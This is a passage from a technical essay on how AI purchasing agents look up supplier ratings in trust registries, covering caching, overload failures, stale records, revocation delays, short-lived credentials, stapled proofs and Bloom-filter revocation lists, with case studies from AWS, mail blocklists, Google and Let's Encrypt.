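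Caches can also put a system in a vulnerable state. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. The purchasing company depends on its caches even more. If a faulty update turned them off, as Apple's configuration error did on Macs in 2020, the company's demand would jump from 167 lookups a second to 10,000, 50 times its limit.

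Huang, Magnusson and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, triggered about 45 per cent, and sudden surges in load played a part in about 35 per cent. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers recovered by dropping or restricting requests.

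The survey shows that metastable failures recur at well-run companies and last for hours, but it cannot be used to estimate their share of all overloads. Companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, and the researchers often had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a failure was metastable. Most overloads may well end when the surge does, without anyone writing a report.

AWS had another failure of this kind on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one of its control systems manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. The system holds a lease on each server, a short-lived record that it has to keep renewing, much as an agent has to renew a cached rating. A fault in a database service prevented renewals for over two and a half hours, and leases gradually expired. When the database came back at 2:25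 a.m., the control system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue.

AWS calls the result "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the control system's machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the leases were back. The collapse had lasted three hours after the original fault was repaired. Virtual machines already running kept working throughout, but customers could not start new ones. A trust registry whose records had all expired during an outage could fail in the same way, but agents that fail closed would also lose the suppliers they already used.

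Engineers cannot find every such weakness in advance. Bronson and colleagues left open the problem of designing systems that resist metastable failures nobody has seen before. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining simulations, mathematical models of queues, and tests on imitation services to predict the conditions in which a particular service becomes vulnerable. A registry's operator could use this approach to test a fleet-wide restart without subjecting real clients to one.

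### When a client takes a refusal for a verdict

A badly configured client may mistake a rate-limit refusal for a judgement about the party it asked about. Mail blocklists, which list internet addresses that send spam, have had this problem for years. A mail server looks up the sender's address through DNS. If the address is on the list, the reply is a number that begins with 127, and if not, the reply is an error meaning that no such name exists. The format has no separate way to tell a client that it has asked too often.

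*Using our public mirrors?* (2021) announced that Spamhaus, a large blocklist operator, would put such messages into the same range of numbers. From March 2021, 127.255.255.255 would mean too many queries, and 127.255.255.254 would mean that the query came through a public resolver, a shared DNS server that looks up names for many users. Spamhaus cannot tell how many queries each of those users sends, so it refuses them all. The notice stressed that the codes do not reflect the sender's reputation, and warned that a server that misreads them might treat every sender as listed or every sender as unlisted. Some administrators later found their servers rejecting legitimate mail because the software treated any reply from Spamhaus as a listing.

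DNSWL, a list of trustworthy mail senders, deliberately gave some heavy users false answers. Its free service allows 100,000 queries a day. According to *Abusive use of dnswl.org infrastructure*, the operators first write to an organisation that exceeds the limit and then refuse its queries, although a refusal can make some resolvers ask more often. If the heavy use continues, the service may answer every query with the code for a highly trusted sender. A client that reads this answer exactly as the format prescribes then lets spam through, and the operators hope that someone will notice and fix the configuration.

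Users may be affected even if they did not send too many queries themselves. In *RCVD_IN_DNSWL_HI false positives*, a discussion on the hosting company Linode's forum, a customer found that DNSWL was returning high-trust answers for spammers. An employee explained that the limit applied to each resolver's address, and that Linode's customers together could easily exceed it. In a reply on DNSWL's mailing list, Leisi (2024) confirmed that heavy users might still receive false high-trust answers. Apache SpamAssassin's *DNS Blocklists* records that the makers of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, removed DNSWL from the default settings and will do the same with any list that deliberately returns wrong answers.

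Blocklists that close down have caused similar errors. When the operator of AHBL shut it in 2014, many mail servers kept querying it. *Reminder: AHBL is Shutting Down* (2014) quotes a last warning from the operator, Brielle Bruns, that from 1 January 2015 the public lists would report every address as listed. Any mail server that still rejected messages from addresses on AHBL's lists would then reject all messages. The notice on AHBL's website, which a user copied into *Must remove dnsbl.ahbl.org from external spamlist*, gave the remaining query load as the reason for the change.

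The measure apparently did little to reduce the load. John Levine reports in *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015) that the queries continued, and that misconfigured servers kept querying a misspelled version of Levine's own list despite years of false listings and insulting error messages. False answers can also come from someone other than the registry's operator. The SANS Internet Storm Center described a company that took over the network addresses of a defunct blocklist, grew tired of the queries and answered yes to all of them.

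Levine's remedy is to have the client test the list. By convention, every working blocklist includes the test address 127.0.0.2 and leaves out 127.0.0.1. A mail server can look up both addresses once a week, and should stop using the list if it finds both listed or neither. A trust registry could provide two invented suppliers for the same purpose, one always rated high and the other always rated low. This would catch a registry that gives the same answer about every supplier, but not one that gives false answers only about particular suppliers.

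Agent registries are better placed than mail blocklists because most answer over the web, which has separate codes for refused requests, and some sign their records. A signature check would catch answers from the company that took over the dead blocklist's addresses, but not false answers signed by the operator itself. A program that treats 429, the code for too many requests, as "supplier not found" would still produce thousands of false refusals in a busy minute.

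### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send the company a request to confirm the safest choice before they proceed. These requests go to a central service staffed by people, not to a trust registry, but the cars depend on its answers much as clients depend on a registry's.

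Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and that the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The company attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. It gives no figures for requests, waiting times or cars that blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot check how much the backlog contributed.

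Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. With a larger fleet, one power cut caused many cars to request confirmation at the same time, and the confirmation service became the bottleneck. A car that waits at a crossing for confirmation fails closed, but standing still there can obstruct an ambulance. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, but the cars then rely more on their own software in conditions where Waymo had previously wanted a second check.

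### Spreading, merging and rationing lookups

The simplest remedy for simultaneous requests is a random delay. If the purchasing company starts its agents at random moments over five minutes, they send about 167 lookups a second from the beginning and stay under the limit. The average agent starts two and a half minutes late, slightly longer than the average wait for a record after the simultaneous restart, so the company gains no speed but avoids the overload and the later surges. It can also give each cached record a random lifetime between 240 and 300 seconds, which makes the surges fade over time without keeping any record longer than before. This increases the number of lookups by about 11 per cent.

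Retries need random delays too. Google recommends that clients wait longer after each failure, by a partly random amount, and that each program have a retry budget, for example 60 retries a minute. For a fleet of 1,000 agents, that budget would allow 1,000 retries a second, five times the registry's limit. The company has room for only about 33 extra requests a second, or two retries a minute for each agent. At that rate, an agent may keep refusing a good supplier for half a minute after the registry has recovered.

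Merging requests reduces the load far more. All 1,000 agents deal with the same 50 suppliers, so a shared cache inside the company could fetch each record once and pass it to every agent. A restart would then need 50 lookups instead of 50,000, and the registry could answer them in a quarter of a second. But the shared cache becomes another service whose failure stops every agent, and one wrong or outdated copy reaches all of them. The cache should include the registry's signature with each record so that the agents can check it.

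Clients that need large parts of a catalogue can download only what has changed. The MCP Registry lets them request the servers updated since a given time. If 1 per cent of the invented catalogue's 20,000 entries changed each hour, an hourly update would take 2 requests instead of 200. But the client has to store the catalogue and apply every change correctly. If it misses one, it may keep trusting a server that the registry has marked as deleted. An occasional full download would correct such errors but add back some of the load.

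A quota for each client stops one heavy user from taking capacity away from everyone else, provided the registry can tell clients apart. DNSWL could not separate the careless users behind Google's public DNS servers from the rest. On one day in October 2011, it counted 33 million queries from those servers, about a sixth of the total. The purchasing company would have the same problem if all its agents shared one account. A single faulty agent that scanned the catalogue at 200 requests a second would use up the allowance, and the registry would refuse the other 999.

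An outsider might also exhaust the quota. If the agents look up every supplier that writes to them, a fraudster can send invoices under thousands of invented names, wait until the registry starts refusing lookups, and then send the invoice they want paid. An agent that fails open would pay it. Separate quotas for each agent, and for lookups about unknown senders, would limit the damage. However, fixed quotas leave capacity unused when some agents are idle, and the registry has to authenticate every agent to enforce them.

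The last option is to answer lookups for the riskiest actions first. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 lookups after the restart concern payments and the rest concern price requests. If the registry answers the payment lookups first, it finishes them in five seconds. While the other lookups wait, agents can ask for prices without a rating, since a mistake there does little harm. AWS made a similar choice in October 2025, when it held back background tasks to keep capacity for requests whose senders were waiting for an immediate reply. Priority is harder to enforce between separate companies, because each has a reason to label all its lookups as payments. The registry could charge more for urgent requests or cap their number, but it would also learn from these labels which suppliers each client is about to pay.

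## Stale copies: the delay between a registry update and the client's decision

Caches and mirrors answer most lookups in place of the registry, but their answers can be out of date. A record is stale if it was correct when the client or a mirror fetched it from the registry, but the registry's operator has changed its conclusion by the time the client uses it.

Suppose a purchasing agent fetches Northgate Paper's record at 11:58, and the registry lowers the company's rating from 82 to 35 at noon. If the agent's copy has a lifetime of 300 seconds, the agent keeps buying from Northgate until 12:03, even though the registry's record is correct and the signature on the copy is genuine. A new lookup after noon would fix this. It would not help if an intruder had entered a false 82 in the registry, because it would return the same false rating, or if an attacker answered it by replaying the old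 signed record.

### From the first failed delivery to the last payment

The agent's cache is only one source of delay. If Northgate stops delivering, the company may go on dealing with it through all of these stages:

| Stage | What ends it | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone notices the problem and reports it | No limit |
| Registry update | The registry's staff change the record | Depends on the registry |
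| Mirror | The mirror makes its next copy | 60 minutes, if it copies hourly |
| Client cache | The agent's own copy expires | 5 minutes |
| Work under way | The agent finishes or cancels what it had started | As long as the task lasts |

No copy is stale during the first two stages, because the operator has not yet changed its conclusion. The agents are still dealing with a supplier that does not deliver, and a shorter cache lifetime would not prevent this.

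The official MCP Registry relies on people for both stages. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the service hosting the code and open an issue on the project's GitHub page. The registry's moderation policy sets no deadline for acting on such a report. It states that users should assume minimal or no moderation and that the list may contain entries that qualify for removal.

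When staff do remove a server, they change its status to "deleted". According to Model Context Protocol's guide for mirrors, this status typically means that the server may be spam, malware or illegal. The entry normally stays readable, and each mirror's operator decides whether to drop it. A mirror that copies names and addresses but ignores the status will keep offering deleted servers however often it updates. Other entries may also be unsafe, because the policy deliberately leaves servers with security vulnerabilities in the list.

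The MCP Registry's operators intend it mainly for mirrors and marketplaces, so most clients would learn of a deletion through a mirror. A mirror's hourly copy may also fail, because the registry does not guarantee its uptime, and the mirror then has to keep the old copy until a later attempt succeeds. As of October 2026, the registry was still a preview, with a warning that its data might be reset.

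Anthropic runs a service that can act as such a mirror. The sample entry in Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* includes the listed server's status and the date of its last change, but not when the mirror last checked the official list. If an entry last changed in January, a client cannot tell from this entry whether the mirror confirmed it a minute ago or last week. The mirror would also need to supply the time of its last successful copy.

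Suppose the purchasing agents get their ratings from a mirror that copies the registry once an hour. In the worst case, the registry lowers a rating just after the mirror copies it, and an agent fetches the old rating just before the mirror copies it again. The agent can then use the wrong rating for 3,600 + 300 = 3,900 seconds, or 65 minutes. At 10 actions a second, that is 39,000 actions if the agent deals only with this supplier. With direct lookups, the maximum is 3,000 actions.

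If the agents divide their actions evenly among 50 suppliers, the company deals with each supplier 200 times a second. With direct lookups, when one supplier's rating falls, the agents' copies of the old rating expire after 150 seconds on average, so the company deals with that supplier about 30,000 more times. The hourly mirror can raise this to 750,000.

An agent could instead count the 300 seconds from when the registry signed the record. This would bring the maximum delay back to 5 minutes, but if the registry signs each record as the mirror copies it, agents would have usable ratings for only 5 minutes in every hour. Copying more often would be better. In the invented catalogue of 20,000 entries, where 1 per cent change each hour, a mirror could update every minute with a single request for the changes. The maximum delay would fall from 65 minutes to 6, and 1,000 such mirrors would send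 only about 17 requests a second if they spread them out.

### Deleted keys that still work

Large cloud services have similar delays when a customer deletes an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use the service. In May 2026 Leon, of the security company Aikido, measured how long Google's servers kept accepting deleted keys (*Google API keys keep working after you delete them*). In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

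Deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of almost 8 to almost 23 minutes. Google told customers in its control panel, when they deleted a key, that it would no longer work.

Google's servers did not all stop accepting a key at the same time. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another. Someone with a stolen key can therefore repeat a refused request until it reaches a server that has not caught up. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance, 20 attempts give a

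1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

chance of at least one success. The purchasing company has the same weakness. If its agents' copies are evenly spread in age, then four minutes after a rating falls, 800 of the 1,000 agents refuse the supplier and 200 still trust it. A supplier that can write to all of them will soon find one that accepts.

Leon measured the delay from outside and could not establish its cause. Leon may have missed the longest delays because the request rate was modest. Leon also found that two other types of Google key stopped working sooner, one in about 5 seconds and the other in about a minute, so the size of Google's network does not make such delays unavoidable. Google closed the report without a fix. As Leon understood it, Google's team regards the delay as a known property of the system, not a security problem.

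The delay at AWS is shorter. According to AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale*, administrators immediately see permission changes in the part of the system where they make them, but the changes take several seconds or longer to reach the part that allows or denies requests. Agavriloae, in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, puts the delay at about 4 seconds. AWS accepts this delay because the second part handles over half a billion requests a second and has to stay fast and available.

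An administrator who deletes a key and sees it disappear from the list therefore still doesn't know whether the servers that make the decisions have stopped accepting it. Trying the deleted key is a better test, but one refusal shows only that one server has the update. Leon advises Google's customers to treat a deletion as taking 30 minutes and to watch for use of the key during that time.

### Speed multiplied by lifetime

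A delay of a few seconds matters little when a person is typing requests by hand. An agent can send hundreds in that time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses the worst case as a formula. Suppose the registry withdraws trust just after a client has fetched a record. The client can go on using the record for its whole lifetime L, and if it acts v times a second, it takes at most

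v × L

actions that it should have refused. With a lifetime of 60 seconds, someone who makes one request a second can make 60 of them, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000. The purchasing agents' maximum of 3,000 is the same formula with v = 10 and L = 300.

Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, borrowed remedies from computer hardware, where several processors keep copies of the same memory and must discard them when one processor changes the original. A simulation compared four of these methods using a sales program that performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and loses its permission at the start.

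| How the program learns of the revocation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|
| Its permission expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| It checks every 23 ticks, with a network delay of 1 tick | 2,400 |
| The central authority notifies it, which takes 5 ticks | 500 |
| Its permission covers only 50 operations | 50 |

The program always works at the same speed, so these results are what the formulas predict. They confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real networks.

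Notification reduces L to the time a message takes to arrive. But the registry must stay in contact with every client, and a client that is offline misses the message. If no message comes, the client cannot tell whether nothing has changed or the connection has broken. The registry could send a regular signal to show the connection works, and clients could discard their copies when the signal stops. Every broken connection would then leave a client without ratings, as an outage does.

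An operation limit lets the client use each record n times before it has to fetch it again. If the registry withdraws trust after k uses, the client can use the outdated record at most n − k more times, however fast it works. Busy clients have to make extra lookups as a result. Parakhin estimates that clients would check the registry for 2 per cent of operations with a limit of 50, and for 10 per cent with a limit of 10.

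The purchasing company could add such a limit with almost no increase in lookups. An agent that divides its actions evenly uses each supplier's record about 60 times in 300 seconds, so a limit of 60 uses would leave the company's demand at about 167 lookups a second. It would also reduce the maximum number of actions one agent could take using an outdated rating from 3,000 to 60. A limit of 50 would raise demand to 200 lookups a second, the company's whole allowance. Because the limit applies to each agent separately, all 1,000 agents together could still deal with the bad supplier up to 60,000 times under a limit of 60.

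A limit on uses is less helpful when clients act slowly. Parakhin also simulated a bank in which ten agents each act in about half the ticks, so that 60 operations last roughly as long as a 120-tick lifetime. The operation limit allowed 32.3 unauthorised operations on average, the lifetime 29.9 and notification 14.9. The lifetime benefited from the timing of the revocation, which came at tick 100, when the permissions had only 20 ticks left. Even so, if a company used only an operation limit, an agent that rarely buys from a supplier could keep the same rating for months, so the company needs a lifetime as well.

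Parakhin points out that an operation limit does not control how much harm each operation does. A hijacked agent could use its 50 permitted operations for the 50 most damaging ones. Even without a hijacking, the purchasing agents' 60 uses in this example could be 60 price requests or 60 payments of $50,000. The company could also set a limit in money, so that an agent has to fetch a supplier's rating again before its total payments to that supplier exceed, say, $10,000.

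### Old permissions and new documents

Even a very short delay can do harm when someone acts as though an update has already taken effect. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes what it calls the "new enemy" problem in the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. In its example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material. If the system checks Bob against a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read what Charlie added.

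The problem is Bob's access to the new text, which Charlie added only after Alice had removed him. A few more seconds with the old text would have mattered little, because Bob could already read it. Two permission changes can cause the same error. For example, Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into it, where they take on the folder's permissions. If a server applies Charlie's change but not Alice's, Bob can read the documents.

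The purchasing company could make this mistake with a confidential price list. Suppose the registry lowers a supplier's rating below 70 at noon. A manager sees the new rating and, at 12:01, uploads a list of the prices the company is willing to pay, for agents to share with any supplier rated 70 or more. The manager assumes that the downgraded supplier is now excluded. But an agent still using the rating it fetched at 11:58 sends that supplier the list, and correcting the rating later can't undo the disclosure.

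Google's remedy is to require permission data at least as recent as the document. When Charlie saves the new text, the service that stores the document requests a token from Zanzibar, which Google calls a "zookie". The token contains the current time, and the service stores it with the new version. When Bob later tries to open the document, the service sends the token to Zanzibar with a request to check whether he may read it. Zanzibar must use data from the time in the token or later. Alice removed Bob before that time, so the data includes his removal.

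This usually adds little delay, because most requests concern documents that have not changed recently. Pang and colleagues report that checks with tokens more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer tokens, and that a nearby data centre could usually answer them. Checks with newer tokens often had to wait for a reply from another region.

In the purchasing example, the price list would carry the time 12:01. The agent would notice that its rating dates from 11:58 and fetch a new one before sending the list. This requires a timestamp in every record and clocks that agree. Google has a database that assigns times in the right order across the world, and the company also runs the services that store the documents. A registry that serves unrelated companies has neither advantage. It could number its updates instead, and the manager's software could store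 the latest number with the price list.

The same rule could cover payments if the company dated each order and required a rating at least as recent as the order. But then every new order would need its own lookup, so the cache would save requests only when an agent took several actions on the same order.

### Work that continues after revocation

A new rating does not stop work that an agent has already started. Suppose an agent checks Northgate's rating at 11:50, places an order and tells its company's bank to pay at the end of the month. The registry lowers Northgate's rating at noon, and by 12:05 every agent refuses to deal with it. The bank still makes the payment weeks later, because it does not consult the registry.

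Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, study this problem for agents whose own permission is revoked. In their example, an agent queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's credential and sees the program exit. The work appears to be over, but the queue has already accepted the job, and a program elsewhere can still turn the reservation into a real transaction. Shutting down that program might also stop legitimate work it is doing under someone else's permission.

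Their remedy first retires the old permission in a central record, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each provider then installs a barrier where it carries out actions, and refuses any that still depend on the retired permission. Work that someone else has independently authorised can continue. The providers must also account for actions they accepted before the barrier and for messages on their way to other providers. The system reports success only when these accounts are complete and consistent. If a provider cannot supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

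Zhu and Wang tested the design with scripted scenarios. A job that an agent had already scheduled still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the permission without installing barriers. It did not go through in two runs that retired the permission and installed barriers, or in one with a restart or one with an outdated process. All 17 scenarios ended as predicted, but none involved a real outside provider. Each provider would have to support the barriers, and the method still could not reverse a completed payment.

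The purchasing company could get much of the benefit by holding each payment in its own software and checking the supplier's rating again just before releasing the money. This adds one lookup per payment, and a registry outage on the due date could delay payment to an honest supplier for goods that have already arrived. If the bank already holds the payment instruction, the company has to cancel it and confirm that the cancellation took effect.

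### How long a copy should last

Shortening the lifetime makes revocations take effect sooner but leaves clients more exposed to outages. If the purchasing company cut it from 300 seconds to 30, no agent would trust a revoked supplier for more than 30 seconds after the revocation. But the agents would send about 1,667 lookups a second instead of 167, and would run out of valid ratings 30 seconds into any outage.

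The connection between the two effects is exact when copies are evenly spread in age. With a lifetime of 300 seconds, the share of copies still usable t seconds into an outage is

1 − t/300.

The share of copies that still show the old rating t seconds after the registry lowers it is also 1 − t/300. One minute after either event, agents can still use 80 per cent of their ratings in an outage, but the same percentage of agents still trust a bad supplier whose rating the registry has lowered.

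The next table applies the formula to longer lifetimes, assuming direct lookups and a 43-minute outage, which is the monthly downtime at 99.9 per cent availability.

| Lifetime | Copies still usable 43 minutes into an outage | Average time for which an agent trusts a revoked supplier | Company's dealings with that supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | 2.5 minutes | 30,000 |
| 1 hour | 28 per cent | 30 minutes | 360,000 |
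| 24 hours | 97 per cent | 12 hours | 8.64 million |

The company can do better by giving each record two time limits. An agent tries to fetch a new copy after 5 minutes, but if the registry does not answer, the agent may keep using the old copy until it is an hour old. When an outage begins, every copy is at most 5 minutes old, so it lasts at least another 55 minutes. A 43-minute outage then causes no false refusals of suppliers that the agents already know. On ordinary days, a revocation still reaches every agent within 5 minutes, and demand stays at about 167 lookups a second.

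This approach uses the last known answer until it reaches a maximum age. A supplier whose rating falls during an outage can therefore stay trusted for up to an hour. A supplier that can block the agents' lookups could also cause this delay itself by blocking them just before its rating falls.

The maximum age can differ between actions. Pang and colleagues found that Google's services could often accept slightly old permission data but sometimes needed a precise limit on its age. The purchasing agents could use an hour-old rating to ask for a price but require one less than a minute old for a large payment. They would then have to stop large payments within a minute of losing contact with the registry, or have a person approve them.

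### When the old rating is too low

A stale copy can also lead agents to keep refusing a supplier whose rating the registry has since raised, perhaps because a complaint was resolved.

People are more likely to notice stale distrust than stale trust. AWS wrote its guidance partly for developers who create a permission and try to use it before the change has taken effect. Their programs fail, so they look for the reason. When a deleted permission keeps working, there is no error message, and the person using it may have good reason not to report it. A company that judges its delays by the complaints it receives will therefore underestimate stale trust.

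Caching bad ratings for much longer than good ones can turn a brief fault at the registry into a long stoppage. A company might choose this policy because trusting a bad supplier usually does more harm than refusing a good one. Suppose good ratings last 5 minutes and bad ones 24 hours, and a fault makes the registry rate every supplier at 0 for 10 minutes. All the good ratings expire during those 10 minutes, and the agents replace them with zeros. After the fault is repaired, the agents go on refusing every supplier for most of a day. The company could empty all the caches, but that would cause the same surge of lookups as a restart.

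If both good and bad ratings lasted 5 minutes, the agents would resume buying within 5 minutes of the repair. Checking bad ratings this often adds little load, because only about one supplier in 50 has one. If a supplier deserves its low rating, the next lookup will return the same rating.

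## Avoiding the live lookup: short-lived credentials, attached proofs and downloaded lists

A purchasing agent can check whether a supplier is in good standing without contacting the registry each time. The supplier can hold a credential that expires so soon that there is little need to revoke it, or attach a recent signed statement from the registry to its messages. Alternatively, the registry can send every client a compact list of all revoked parties. The agent then decides from data it already has or receives from the supplier, so it can keep working during a registry outage until that data is too old to use.

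The web has tried all three designs for certificates, on a scale that no agent registry has reached.

### Why Let's Encrypt closed its live service

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites, answered live requests for certificate status over OCSP for about ten years and switched the service off on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025) reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the load peaked earlier that year at about 340 billion requests a month. Servers donated by the company Akamai handled most of them, but about 15,000 requests a second still reached Let's Encrypt's own machines.

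Aas gives privacy as the main reason for the closure. A browser that asks about a certificate tells the issuer which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Let's Encrypt did not keep this information, but it could have done so by accident or under a legal order. *CRLite*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, notes that browsers also usually sent these requests unencrypted, so anyone on the network path could read them. Encryption would hide a purchasing agent's lookups from the network, but the registry would still learn which suppliers the company deals with and how often.

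The other reason was cost. OCSP took up considerable resources every year, and Let's Encrypt had been publishing downloadable revocation lists (CRLs) since 2022.

Let's Encrypt stopped putting its OCSP service's address into new certificates more than 90 days before it closed the service. By August every certificate that contained the address had expired, so browsers had no reason to contact the service. The mail blocklist AHBL could not remove its address from its clients' settings, and they kept querying it after it closed. Google's certificate business, Google Trust Services, postponed the end of its OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because some customers still depended on OCSP and asked for more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

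### Credentials that expire within days

To get a short-lived credential, a supplier proves to the issuer that it controls its name and key. The issuer signs a credential with an expiry date a few days away. Before that date, the supplier's software repeats the proof and collects a new credential. The issuer can withdraw its trust by refusing the next renewal. The client checks only the signature and the date, using its own clock.

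Let's Encrypt made certificates of this kind generally available in January 2026. They last 160 hours, just over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) calls revocation unreliable and says that someone who steals the key to an ordinary certificate may be able to use it for up to 90 days. If the theft happens at a random point in the certificate's life, the thief has 45 days on average, or 80 hours with a short-lived certificate. Site owners have to request the short-lived certificates, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default because many owners have not fully automated their renewals. The default lifetime will fall from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

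The whole industry is moving in the same direction. Certificate issuers and browser makers agree common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, which voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour and five abstentions, with support from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The steps, as listed in GlobalSign's *Upcoming Changes to TLS Validity FAQs*, are:

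| From | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

According to the ballot, revocation protects users only if someone reports the problem, the issuer revokes the certificate and the browser learns of the revocation in time. Expiry depends only on the browser, and browsers enforce it very reliably.

The ballot also limits how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain. The limit was 398 days until March 2026, is now 200 days and will fall to 10 days in 2029. Without it, an issuer could sign a new certificate based on a year-old check. A trust registry could make the same mistake with ratings. If it re-signs Northgate's rating of 82 every five minutes but reviews complaints once a month, a newly signed rating may be based on a review that is weeks old.

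With short-lived credentials, the issuer must be reachable at every renewal. A website that renews its 160-hour certificate halfway through can wait out an outage of 80 hours. A supplier that renews a five-minute credential halfway through can wait out only two and a half minutes. After that the credential expires, and every client that enforces the expiry date refuses the supplier.

The load on the registry also changes, because requests come from suppliers instead of clients. If the purchasing company's 50 suppliers each renew every 150 seconds, the registry receives one request every three seconds, compared with 167 a second from the company's agents. But a registry with a million suppliers would receive about 6,700 a second, many of them for suppliers that nobody is dealing with.

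A six-day credential, though short-lived for a website, lasts a very long time for an agent. A purchasing agent taking 10 actions a second could transact with a revoked supplier 5.76 million times before the supplier's 160-hour credential expired.

### Proof that the other party brings

A website can fetch an OCSP reply about its own certificate and send both to each visitor, a practice known as stapling. With a trust registry, Northgate's server would regularly request a signed statement containing Northgate's name, key and status, and the times of issue and expiry. Northgate would send this statement at the start of every connection. The purchasing agent would check the expiry time, then verify the signature and Northgate's key as it would after a lookup.

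One statement serves all of Northgate's customers, and the registry does not learn who they are.

The drawback is that the supplier being checked delivers the evidence. A revoked supplier can keep presenting its last good statement until it expires, then send none. An agent that accepts suppliers without a statement then has no protection. An agent that makes a live lookup instead is again exposed to outages and overload, which a supplier that can block lookups can exploit. An agent that refuses suppliers without a statement also turns away honest ones that have not set up stapling.

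On the web, a certificate extension called Must-Staple addressed missing statements by telling browsers to expect a stapled reply. Someone who stole the certificate's key could not remove this instruction. But Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested the extension. Let's Encrypt began rejecting such requests on 7 May 2025 because it would soon stop providing OCSP replies.

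A site owner who used Must-Staple risked losing visitors whenever the server failed to fetch a reply, and gained protection only if someone stole the key. Low demand therefore does not show that the method fails technically. Suppliers would have the same reason not to attach statements unless large customers insisted. Partial adoption would still help. If 45 of the purchasing company's 50 suppliers attached statements, live lookups would fall from 167 a second to about 17.

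### A list of everything revoked

A client that stores a complete list can check any party without contacting anyone, and the other party doesn't have to supply a proof. The obstacle has been the size of the lists. According to Mozilla, certificate issuers publish about 3,000 active CRLs totalling 300 MB, which a browser would have to download again regularly to stay up to date.

Google's Chrome browser avoids this by downloading only a selection of revocations. Its recent lists are about 600 kB and contain some 35,000 of the four million, or about 1 per cent. Mozilla objects that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason and some of those probably involve security problems that the owner preferred not to mention.

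In 2017 Larisch and colleagues proposed CRLite, a way to send every revocation to every browser. It packs the revocations into a chain of Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a name, the software uses fixed formulas to turn it into several positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To test a name, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the name is certainly not in the filter. If all of them are 1, either the name was added or other names happened to set the same bits, which produces a false match.

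In a small example, a registry has five suppliers and has revoked two, Birch and Oak. The first layer has eight bits, numbered 0 to 7, and formulas turn each name into two bit positions. Adding Birch and Oak sets bits 1, 3, 4 and 6. The registry then tests every supplier in good standing and finds that Northgate matches by accident. Adding Northgate to a second layer, which has four bits and different formulas, sets bits 0 and 2.

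| Supplier | Layer 1 positions | Match | Layer 2 positions | Match | Client's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 1, 4 | Yes | 1, 2 | No | Revoked |
| Oak | 3, 6 | Yes | 0, 3 | No | Revoked |
| Northgate | 3, 4 | Yes, by accident | 0, 2 | Yes | In good standing |
| Ash | 0, 4 | No | Not needed | | In good standing |
| Elm | 2, 6 | No | Not needed | | In good standing |

All five conclusions are correct. If Oak had also matched the second layer by accident, the registry would have put Oak in a third layer and kept adding layers until one produced no false matches.

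The method is exact only for names the registry tested. Suppose a new supplier, Pine, joins the next day and happens to match the first layer but not the second. A client with yesterday's filters would wrongly treat Pine as revoked. Whoever builds the filters therefore needs a full list of valid names as well as revoked ones, and the client needs a way to tell which names the filters cover. For web certificates, public transparency logs provide the full list.

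Chaining saves space because the first layer can be imprecise. A Bloom filter needs about

1.44 × log₂(1/p)

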